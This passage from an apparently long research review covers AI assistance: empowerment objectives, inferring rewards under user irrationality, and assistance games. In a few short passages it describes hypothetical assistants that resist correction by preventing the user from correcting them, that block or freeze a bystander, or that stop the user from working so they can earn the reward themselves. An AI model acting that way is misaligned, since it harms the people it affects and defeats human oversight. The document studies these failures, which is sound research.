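Here r̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the possible reward functions, and V̄(s) is the average return the assistant could still earn from s once it knows the true reward function. Later rewards also count for less, because the discount factor is (1 − p)γ. This turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP.

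Suppose the driver can run errands at the edge of town, for an average reward of 1 per step, or wait in the centre for no reward. Once a customer calls, the expected return is 5 from the edge and 8 from the centre. The substitute reward is (1 − p) + 5p at the edge and 8p in the centre, so waiting in the centre is better if p is above ¼. The driver therefore does better by staying flexible when a customer is likely to call soon.

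Unlike empowerment, V̄ weights each option by how much people are likely to want it. In the hall example, an assistant waiting for instructions would make sure it could still open the kitchen. Using V̄ requires a distribution over rewards, but the assistant doesn't have to infer anything from the user's behaviour.

V̄ measures the assistant's ability to act for the user, not the user's ability to act. If the assistant can influence whether it receives new instructions, it might stay capable of pursuing its present objective by preventing the user from correcting it, or move so far away that the user can no longer reach it. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes that the reward arrives whatever the assistant does.

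Experiments on two small grids gave mixed results. The researchers penalised an assistant for changing how well it could pursue 20 randomly chosen goals, and compared it with one that pursued only its initial goal. They corrected both after ten steps and scored them on 1,000 random reward functions. In the grid where the assistant could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, the penalised assistant did better on 78% of the functions. In the grid where the danger was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers were unsure why.

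### Code suggestions that stop in time

Programming assistants often start with a useful suggestion and then continue in a direction the programmer did not intend. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used empowerment to decide where a suggestion should stop. If the programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over what follows, so the assistant can write them. Once several continuations are plausible, the assistant should leave the choice to the programmer.

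The Empower method takes existing programs and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. It selects the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to produce exactly that text, so nobody has to rate the suggestions. For example, if the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.84 after three words and 0.34 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

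A word's predictability is only loosely linked to empowerment. A word's influence cannot exceed the uncertainty about it, so predictable words have little influence. But unpredictable words can also have little influence. For example, the wording of a comment may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

In simulations where a language model played the programmer, assistants trained with Empower raised the programmer's success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over assistants trained to write a fixed number of words. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the Empower assistant and a version of the same model without this training, whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

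| Measure | Empower | Same model with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use Empower. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. Multiplying the first and third rows gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other version, so most participants preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. These measures don't show whether participants solved more problems with Empower. All the tasks came from programming competitions, where the style and difficulty differ from everyday code.

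### People who happen to be in the way

An assistant often affects people other than the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander to the block grid. The bystander has goals too, but the assistant works only for the user. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

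They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind to increase the user's empowerment or to act on the user's inferred goal. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence was:

| What the assistant can do | Increases empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
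| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way, and one stood on the bystander's goal until the end. Others did harm by doing nothing, for example by leaving the bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit. Assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's plans.

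The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable kinds of assistant, where empowerment did less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for the result in the last row. When the assistant estimated the user's empowerment, it assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it planned around the bystander's movements instead of stopping them. Empowerment's advantage may therefore depend on how they computed it.

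Any assistant that maximises J_U alone can cause the same problem, because J_U includes other people only as far as the user cares about them. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

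A plain sum also ignores who has how much influence. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine the power I_h of each person h so that those with little power count most:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

The parameter ξ determines how strongly inequality lowers the combined value. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined value of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total is still 4 bits, but the combined value falls to about −0.09. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason to free the bystander in the corner.

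### Being able to is not the same as being better off

The main objection to empowerment is that it measures how much a person is able to do, not whether they benefit. People often pursue a goal by giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might try to stop them from having the child.

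Effective empowerment also gives the assistant no reason to unlock the kitchen for a user who always wants to go there. In the hall, this user always takes the same action, so the action carries no information and their effective empowerment is 0 whether the kitchen is locked or open.

Heitzig and Potham object that mutual information says little about whether people can attain goals. They propose to count attainable goals directly. For every possible goal g, the assistant estimates C_g, the probability that the user would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The user's power is then

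I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where they suggest ζ = 2. Four certain goals give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as in the room with four doors. Four goals that each succeed half of the time give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so reliability counts for a lot. The measure also allows for people's limits. Four open doors are less useful to someone who cannot read the signs on them, although the channel capacity is still 2 bits.

The assistant still doesn't need to know the user's goal, but it needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, a requirement Myers and colleagues wanted to avoid. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that pursuing human power in this way might be safer than pursuing estimated utility. Their case rests on theory and stylised examples. By this measure, a family still counts as less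 powerful if it can attain fewer goals, even if it has the one it wanted.

People with many options may also fail to choose in line with their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats people as disempowered if their judgements or actions do not fit what they value. For example, an assistant might convince someone who cares about a forest that economic needs matter more, without the person noticing the pressure or losing any options.

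Those who favour empowerment concede much of this. Myers and colleagues say that perhaps the main risk of their method is that it may conflict with the user's goals. They reply that effective empowerment at least focuses on the states people's behaviour leads to, rather than all possible states. This helps if the behaviour reflects a range of goals, but not if the user has a single fixed goal. Du and colleagues say that empowerment is not the best method when the assistant can infer the goal accurately, and suggest combining empowerment with goal inference.

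*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes one such combination. The less certain the assistant is about what the user wants, the more it should favour policies that preserve the user's options. It should also consider how its actions will affect the user's beliefs and preferences, because these influence which options the user later takes. An assistant following this advice would help the family prepare for a child once it was confident that they wanted one, but to know when it can be that confident, it still has to infer something about their reward.

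## Can the user's reward be inferred from what the user does?

The usual way to estimate what someone wants is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that explains their behaviour. Gori and colleagues point out that some reward function always makes the observed behaviour optimal. For example, it can give 1 for whatever the user did and 0 for everything else. The problem is that many other reward functions fit the behaviour equally well.

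Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the user's preferences unchanged. Some of it disappears with more observation. A person who turns right at the end of a corridor may be heading for the kitchen or the bathroom, and watching them in a building with a different layout would show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that can remain however much the assistant observes, if it doesn't know how rational the user is.

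### A user who always picks left

Suppose a machine offers one drink on the left and another on the right, and the user always picks left. From now on, an assistant will fetch the drink. At least three kinds of user would have behaved in this way:

| User | Reward for the left drink | Reward for the right drink | How they choose | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | take the better drink | fetch the left drink |
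| Perverse | −1 | 1 | take the worse drink | fetch the right drink |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | take the left drink out of habit | fetch either |

Watching for longer doesn't help. All three users pick left with probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the assistant's belief unchanged, even after a thousand drinks. Suppose the assistant considers only the first two users and gives the rational one a probability of q. Fetching the left drink then has an expected reward of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive if q is above ½. Most people would put q close to 1, but they would base that on what they think of people in general, since nothing this user does can confirm it.

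Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. A planner is a user model for someone who never acts at random. Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. The user with the habit is an example. The habit doesn't depend on the rewards, so this user might just as well love the drink on the right.

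The theorem assumes that the assistant already knows the user's whole policy, including what the user would do in situations that have not come up. Observing more of the user's choices would therefore give the assistant no new information.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much the assistant can lose. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Fetching the wrong drink instead of the right one loses 2 points. An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, whether the user is rational or perverse, and no other policy has a better worst case.

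### Why the simplest explanation may be useless

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out perverse users. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the reward function and the planner.

Any explanation that fits must contain the user's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. But some crude explanations are hardly any longer:

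- The user gets 1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The user gets −1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.
- All rewards are 0, and the user follows the policy regardless.

Each of these explanations needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all of them are among the simplest, but none is useful to an assistant. If the first were true, someone who gets lost and turns back would have wanted the detour, and an assistant would help them by preserving all their mistakes.

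A sensible explanation would have to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people are willing to pay. A complete explanation would have to account for why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex.

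Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. Simplicity may still favour one of the two explanations. If the assistant halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits makes the shorter one about a thousand times as likely. But which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose the language.

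A single habit can often be read as either serving a person's reward or working against it, even though few people act against their own reward in everything they do. Someone who opens a news site whenever they start on their tax return may enjoy the break or regret it every time. A helpful assistant would load the site faster if they enjoy it, and make the site harder to reach if they regret it.

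### How accurate does the assistant think the user is?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. Observation alone can't supply these. People rely on such assumptions when they judge one another, and their judgements often agree. Gori and colleagues similarly note that their own model's claim that a user maximises some reward function is unfalsifiable, and that it implies nothing about what is good for the user until the modeller restricts the possible reward functions.

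The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational. Like the error-prone assistant in the block game, they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is their precision. Assuming that β is positive rules out the perverse user. When there are only two directions to choose from, this amounts to assuming that the user's accuracy a, the probability that they pick the right one, is above ½.

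An assistant can do harm if it gets a wrong. Suppose a user is equally likely to want A or B and then takes three actions towards A. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A should be

a³ / (a³ + (1 − a)³).

An assistant that assumes an accuracy of 90% arrives at a belief of 0.729 / 0.730, or 0.999. If the user's true accuracy is 60%, the belief should be 0.216 / 0.280, or 0.77. The assistant expects to be wrong about once in 730 such cases, but it will be wrong in 23% of them. If it acts once its belief passes 5/6, the threshold from the file example, it will have acted after the first click, which takes its belief to 0.9. With the correct model, its belief of 0.77 would still be below the threshold, and it would wait for a fourth click towards A.

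The assistant can partly correct this by watching for longer, since a user whose clicks keep going back and forth is evidently not 90% accurate. But the user's consistency only shows how far their accuracy is from 50%, not whether it is above or below. A user who wants A and is right 90% of the time takes three actions towards A with probability 0.729, and so does a user who wants B and is right only 10% of the time. If the assistant initially thinks these two cases are equally likely, the probability it assigns to A stays at ½ however long it watches.

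In particular situations, people may be wrong most of the time, even if it is reasonable to assume that they are right more often than not. Suppose the user wants B, but the button for B looks like a decoration, so nine out of ten clicks go to A. An assistant that assumes most clicks are right will, on average, become more certain of the wrong goal with each click. This is worse than misjudging the amount of random error. An assistant that expects 90% accuracy from a user with 60% accuracy becomes confident too early, but its belief still settles on the right goal in the long run.

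Noisy rationality also doesn't determine how strong a preference is. If a user picks the left drink 90% of the time, the model implies that β times the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. The user may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weak preference and choose carefully. An assistant must know which is true to decide whether fetching the preferred drink is worth an interruption. Other choices can reveal this only if the user is equally careful in all of them.

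Some researchers therefore let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models on people's feedback, describes earlier methods that fit β separately for each person or adjust it to the kind of feedback. It objects to lowering β for a whole scenario in which people tend to be biased, because this also discounts the answers of those who avoided the bias.

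According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard user models are well known to be wrong in most applications, but there had been little research on how much error the inference can tolerate. One remedy is to add more psychological detail to the user model by hand, and another is to learn the model from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions an earlier attempt to learn the user model and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. Even a correct user model may not be enough, as when a literal assistant's belief in the block game reaches its upper limit.

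### Forgetful and inattentive users

Models from cognitive science replace the general-purpose β with specific reasons for mistakes, such as forgetting things, overlooking them or planning only a few steps ahead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models of people who plan sensibly from false beliefs. It also describes a way to test whether someone's choices fit a reward function combined with a cost of gathering information, and to estimate both from those choices.

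*More Than Irrational* applies the idea to memory. A simulated user starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. The room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward for reaching the arm of the T that has the same object. At each step, the user may forget what they saw, with a probability that differs between users. Otherwise, the user acts almost optimally on what they remember, following a policy that takes the forgetting into account.

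The resulting behaviour looks familiar. A user with perfect memory glances at the object and walks straight to the correct arm. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, the user looks at the object for longer before leaving. At 0.7, they set off, forget and go back to check. A user who forgets everything immediately doesn't look at the object and picks an arm at random.

The assistant tries to infer the forgetting rate from the user's actions. It considers several possible rates and, for each, several memories that the user might have at that moment. After every action, it simulates how these memories could have faded and what a user with each memory would have done, then gives more weight to the rates that made the observed action likely. With eleven possible rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the estimate was off by 0.0087 on average after 100 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 20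 to 30 steps. But different rates can produce similar actions. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

In a second experiment, the assistant used these estimates to choose what kind of help to give. It rarely intervened for users with forgetting rates up to 0.3, and gave more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful users. It mostly told the most forgetful users which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

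All the users were simulated, and they forgot in the way the assistant assumed. The true rate of forgetting was always one of the eleven rates the assistant considered. The assistant also knew the maze and the reward, so it never had to decide whether a user who went back to the bottom room was forgetful or liked the room. The study shows that an assistant can infer someone's limits when it knows what they want. The first three views require it to infer what someone wants when it knows their limits, or to infer both at once.

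In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) do the same for attention, again with simulated users and a known reward. Their drivers cross a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice on which the car may slip. Each driver notices only some of these objects. Drivers tend to notice what matters for the route, but may also have a bias, such as habitually ignoring ice.

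One experiment tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice. The method started with the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between two cones. It could also adjust the driver's randomness and impatience. Even so, the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed only the first, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

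This result is consistent with Gori and colleagues' remark that a fitting reward always exists, because Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of bonus. If the reward function could assign any number to any action in any state, the assistant would get a good fit but learn nothing about what the driver wants. The experiment shows that restricting the reward functions can expose a wrong user model, since the model then fails to fit the behaviour.

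In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated each driver's biases from 125 trips. The estimates were accurate for a tendency to ignore cones, but less accurate for a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias seldom affects their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to later work to infer rewards and biases together and to test the method on people.

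### People who look only a few steps ahead

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from people to infer both the reward and a limitation. In one simulated task, 52 people crossed a road on foot, scoring points for making progress and finishing early, and losing points for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway.

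Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that share one reward function but count rewards explicitly over different numbers of steps, with a rough estimate for everything later. On the motorway, these horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another part of the model learned how to mix the policies in each situation, since people may look less far ahead when a car is close. The researchers then tested how often each method's most likely action matched what people did in new episodes:

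| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| With foresight that depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for people's limited foresight improved predictions of their actions in both tasks, but plain imitation, which learns what people do in each situation without modelling why, predicted them better. In the motorway task, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as imitation.

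Accurate predictions of what the user does are weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparing predictions cannot distinguish the two versions. The problem can also arise in less extreme cases, as in Milli and Dragan's example of a model that predicts better but infers goals worse.

Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards that the standard method and their own method inferred for each person. The average correlation was about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking, roughly as high as between repeated runs of the same method. So the inferred reward doesn't depend much on which of the two user models is used. But both methods assume that people pursue what they want. If that assumption is wrong, both could infer similar but mistaken rewards, and the correlation would be just as high.

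The inferred reward did not always match what people did. In all ten traffic situations that the researchers compared, the inferred reward was higher for moving up the map than for standing still, but in six of them participants stood still more often. If the model is right, people wanted to move on but held back because of how they planned. They may instead have disliked being close to cars, in which case they were doing what they wanted.

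The researchers looked for independent support in questionnaires. People whose inferred foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. When the analysis accounted for task scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. More impulsive people changed their foresight more when a vehicle was near, but this was clear only on the motorway, where repeated training runs gave rather different estimates of the change. If these links hold up, they suggest that the model measures something real about how people plan, but they would not show that it has found the right reward.

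### Asking the user, or finding out how they decide

Asking the user what they want seems the obvious solution. When the user who is right 60% of the time has clicked towards A three times, the assistant's belief that they want A is 0.77. If the user then says they want A, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, the belief rises to about 0.985, a larger increase than seven more clicks towards A would give.

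Under the theorem, though, a user's answer to a question is another action. The assistant still needs a user model that relates what people say to what they want, and a perverse user could give the wrong answer every time. Asking helps because it is often easier to justify assuming that users answer sincerely than assuming that they click correctly 90% of the time, at least when the question is which file someone wants.

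Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that self-reports are enough for harder questions. What people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. In one experiment they cite, participants judged which choice in a gamble was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

How someone reaches a decision may reveal more about what they want than the decision itself. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better one, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence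 that he will. Alice is rational in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

If Alice were a program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a person, we would need to know what their brain processes represent. Where Alice looks before she decides might offer a clue, but interpreting it also requires an assumption about how people think.

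### A test with known goals

The most direct test would use people whose goals are already known. Experimenters could assign goals, pay participants for reaching them and see whether the inference method recovers the goals without being given them. Kim and colleagues' tasks come close, because participants played for points and an inferred reward can be checked against the scoring rule. The tile experiment that Milli and Dragan analysed was already a test of this kind, and its result is a reason not to assume that more psychological detail will help.

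An informative test would have to include people who do the same thing for different reasons. In the T-shaped maze, experimenters could pay some participants to visit the bottom room and distract others so that they forget what they saw there. Both groups would keep going back. A method that separates preferences from mistakes should distinguish the two groups, and the answers to which it assigns 90% probability should be right about 90% of the time. Experimenters could then have an assistant act on each method's inferences and compare how much participants earn. The comparison should include assistants that assume noisy rationality and assistants that ask one question.

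Such a test would still assume that participants want the money, but few people would dispute that. It is harder to tell whether a method that works for assigned goals also works for the person with the tax return and the news site. Nobody assigned that person a goal, so there is no known goal to check the result against.

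## Is it better to learn the reward first or while helping?

An assistant can infer the user's reward before it starts to help or while it is helping. Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained the comparison in an interview on the TalkRL podcast.

In the first design, *reward learning*, one module interacts with the user and estimates the reward function. A second module then acts to maximise the estimate. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan of this kind that alignment researchers once discussed, which was to apply inverse reinforcement learning to a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function.

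In the second design, which Shah calls *assistance*, a single policy both learns about θ and helps the user, as in the POMDP of the first view. Learning about θ has no value of its own, so the assistant does it only when it expects to help better as a result.

The first module may pass on a belief b instead of a single guess. If the second module acts alone and learns nothing more, it can replace the uncertain reward by its average,

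r̄ = Σ_θ b(θ) · r_θ,

because maximising the expected return over all θ then gives the same policy as maximising the return under r̄. What remains is an ordinary MDP, which is the main practical attraction of learning first.

Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance problem with two phases. At first, the user and the assistant only communicate, and then the assistant acts without asking anything further. An assistant without this restriction could still keep the phases apart. So if the user model is right and the designer can find the assistant's best policy, that policy gives the user at least as much expected reward as the best two-phase policy.

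### A pie for Alice

In Shah's example, an assistant has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three use the same crust.

Suppose it is five o'clock and Alice will be home at six. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another half hour. The right pie is worth 12 to her, a wrong one is worth nothing, and every ten minutes she waits after six costs 1. If the three fillings are equally likely, the assistant can expect:

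| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Alice waits | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start at once | 1/3 | 30 minutes | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Ask Alice at six, then make the whole pie | 1 | 90 minutes | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| Make the crust, ask at six, then fill it | 1 | 30 minutes | 12 − 3 = 9 |

The third plan is not available under reward learning, because the assistant asks a question between two steps of the work. The plan also depends on an answer that the assistant doesn't have yet but expects to get.

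Learning while helping does better here because Alice can't answer the phone at five. If she could, an assistant that asked first would also earn 9. Learning first loses no reward when the user can answer every relevant question at the start.

A designer could also alternate between the two modules, updating the reward estimate after every action. If the second module used the hindsight calculation, the assistant would make the crust first, since that is the right first step for every filling. But if answering took Alice any effort, the assistant would then wait instead of asking her. Frequent updates therefore bring part of the benefit of learning while helping, and the rest requires a plan that takes future learning into account.

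### Questions that change the plan

Both designs allow *active learning*, in which the assistant chooses its own questions. Shah argues that an assistant with a single policy can limit itself to questions whose answers would affect what it does.

Suppose the assistant also doesn't know which of four plates Alice would like, all equally likely, and three of them are in the dishwasher. Asking about the plate would yield log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, while asking about the filling would yield only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A module that picks the most informative question would ask about the plate, even though only one is clean. An assistant that picks questions by their effect on the user's return would ask about the filling, which raises the pie's expected value from 4 to 12.

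If the assistant will serve the same user for years, learning the reward first has an advantage over asking only what matters for the present task, because the assistant can reuse the fuller estimate for other tasks. It also lets the designer check the estimate before the assistant acts on it.

The single policy is also harder to compute and depends on a model of how people respond to help. Laidlaw and colleagues say researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks for these two reasons. Reward learning also needs a user model, but only to interpret the feedback.

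Early experiments were accordingly small. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant had ten time steps to find out which objects a user was collecting and help collect them. It also learned from the user standing still. In one experiment, the pair earned an average reward of 4.7, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

### Advice to users with unknown biases

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski, compares assistants for people who face a new problem. An architect, for example, may know a good design when they see one but be unable to write down a reward function for it. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant starts with only a list of possible reward functions and biases. It suggests actions, and the user decides.

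The user model has two steps. The user first thinks of an action a, and is more likely to think of one that looks good to them. They then compare it with the suggested action a′ and switch with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

Q is the return the user expects from an action, which reflects any mistakes in how they see the problem, and β₂ is how precisely they compare these returns. With β₂ = 1, a user accepts 88% of suggestions that look 2 points better and 12% of those that look 2 points worse. In Dieckow and Murena's model, by contrast, users accept good and bad advice with the same probability α.

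To choose its advice, the assistant simulates many futures. Each simulation draws one possible user from the assistant's current belief, with a particular reward function and biases, and plays out a series of suggestions and reactions. The results go into a search tree that branches at each reaction. If a suggested museum would please half of the possible users and put off the other half, the simulations in the "refused" branch come only from users who dislike museums, and the assistant searches for the best next suggestion for them. The value of suggesting the museum therefore includes the benefit of learning from the user's reaction.

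De Peuter and Kaski compared this assistant with three that take over the work:

- The first watches the user for a while, infers their reward and biases, and finishes the task alone, using the average reward r̄.
- The second asks the user to choose between pairs of finished solutions, selects these questions by the information it expects from them, and then does the whole task alone.
- The third works alone by default, but can hand single steps back to the user and learn from what they do.

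One task was to plan a day trip from 100 places covering 20 topics. The trip had to fit into 12 hours, and its value depended on the user's interests and on how much they minded admission fees. All the users were simulated. They judged routes by eye, and about half of them refused to add any place more than 500 metres from the current route. Over 75 runs, users with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than users with any of the other three assistants once they had made 18 choices. Users with a version that could also change the trip directly were ahead after 8 choices.

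In the other task, the user decided for 50 steps how much of three products to make, and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. The average returns over 20 runs were:

| Assistant | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Hands single steps back to the user | 163.1 |
| Infers the reward first, then works alone | 165.6 |
| Gives advice and can also act | 175.0 |
| Gives advice only | 185.5 |
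| Works alone and knows the true reward | 187.6 |

The advising assistant did almost as well as one that already knew the reward, but it needed the user's attention throughout. When users could spare only a few actions, they did best with an assistant that worked alone from the start and relied on its initial belief.

The results are weaker evidence for learning while helping than they look. The assistant that handed steps back to the user also learned during the task, and De Peuter and Kaski included it to represent the approach of Shah and colleagues. It did no better than the assistant that inferred the reward first, although the result for that assistant comes from the best of several times for it to take over. The advising assistant inferred rewards slightly more accurately than the others, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain its lead. They attribute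 more of the lead to the user's ability to ignore bad advice, since the user could not stop an assistant that acted on a bad estimate.

This protection works only if users recognise bad advice. The simulated users judged advice using the same model that the assistant used to predict them, and the experiments did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

### A house without the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a single policy on a much larger problem, their Minecraft game in which only the user sees the house plan. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games, so the assistant cannot store a probability for each one.

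Placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward if it brings the site closer to the plan and subtracts 1 if it takes the site further away. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to help dig out a foundation after the user has marked its outline, but much more to help with decorations.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the rewards alone. It easily built a house when it knew the plan. Without the plan, most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. A simulated user working alone finished 71% of the house with 200 actions. The PPO assistant contributed 0%, or 7% after several adjustments. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the user from building so that it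 can do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, which requires knowing the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know the plan or what the user will do next, so AssistanceZero predicts both. A neural network takes the history of the game and outputs promising actions for the assistant, the reward still to come, the user's next action and the probability of each kind of block at each position.

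If the network gives wood a probability of 0.7 at some position, for example, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The search uses such estimates as follows:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well so far in the search, that the network recommends or that the search has seldom tried.
2. It draws a reaction from the network's prediction of what the user will do.
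3. It adds both actions to the history, lets the network predict the plan again and calculates the expected reward from the new prediction.
4. It continues until it reaches a history it has not yet examined. There it adds the network's estimate of the remaining reward and updates the average value of the actions that led there.

Since the third step repeats the prediction after an imagined reaction, the search can allow for what the user's next action would reveal.

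The network learns from practice games with a simulated user and a known plan, so the researchers can correct its predictions directly instead of relying on the rewards alone. The assistant trained this way built 27% of the house. The user's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house. The assistant did just as well when it took the network's recommended actions without search, so the search mattered only during training.

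Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks, somewhat like reward learning, but its prediction changes after every action, and its search can take these future changes into account. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether the part that plans can allow for later learning, and little on whether the assistant has one module or two.

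### Which simulated user, and which real ones

The simulated user also had to resemble real players. The researchers recorded five people in 18 games, half of them with an expert player as assistant, and compared eight user models. Models that maximised the reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well, but their small errors added up, so they built too little. The best compromise used a search guided by an imitation model. After ten minutes alone, it had finished 75% of a house, compared with 80% for people and 41% for imitation without search.

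Laidlaw and colleagues used this user model to compare their assistant with two others, whose training resembled common ways of training language models. The *pretrained* assistant learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it assigned a high probability to its prediction, much like autocomplete for code. The *fine-tuned* assistant was the pretrained one after further training to imitate the expert assistant in the recordings.

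| Assistant | House finished | User's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
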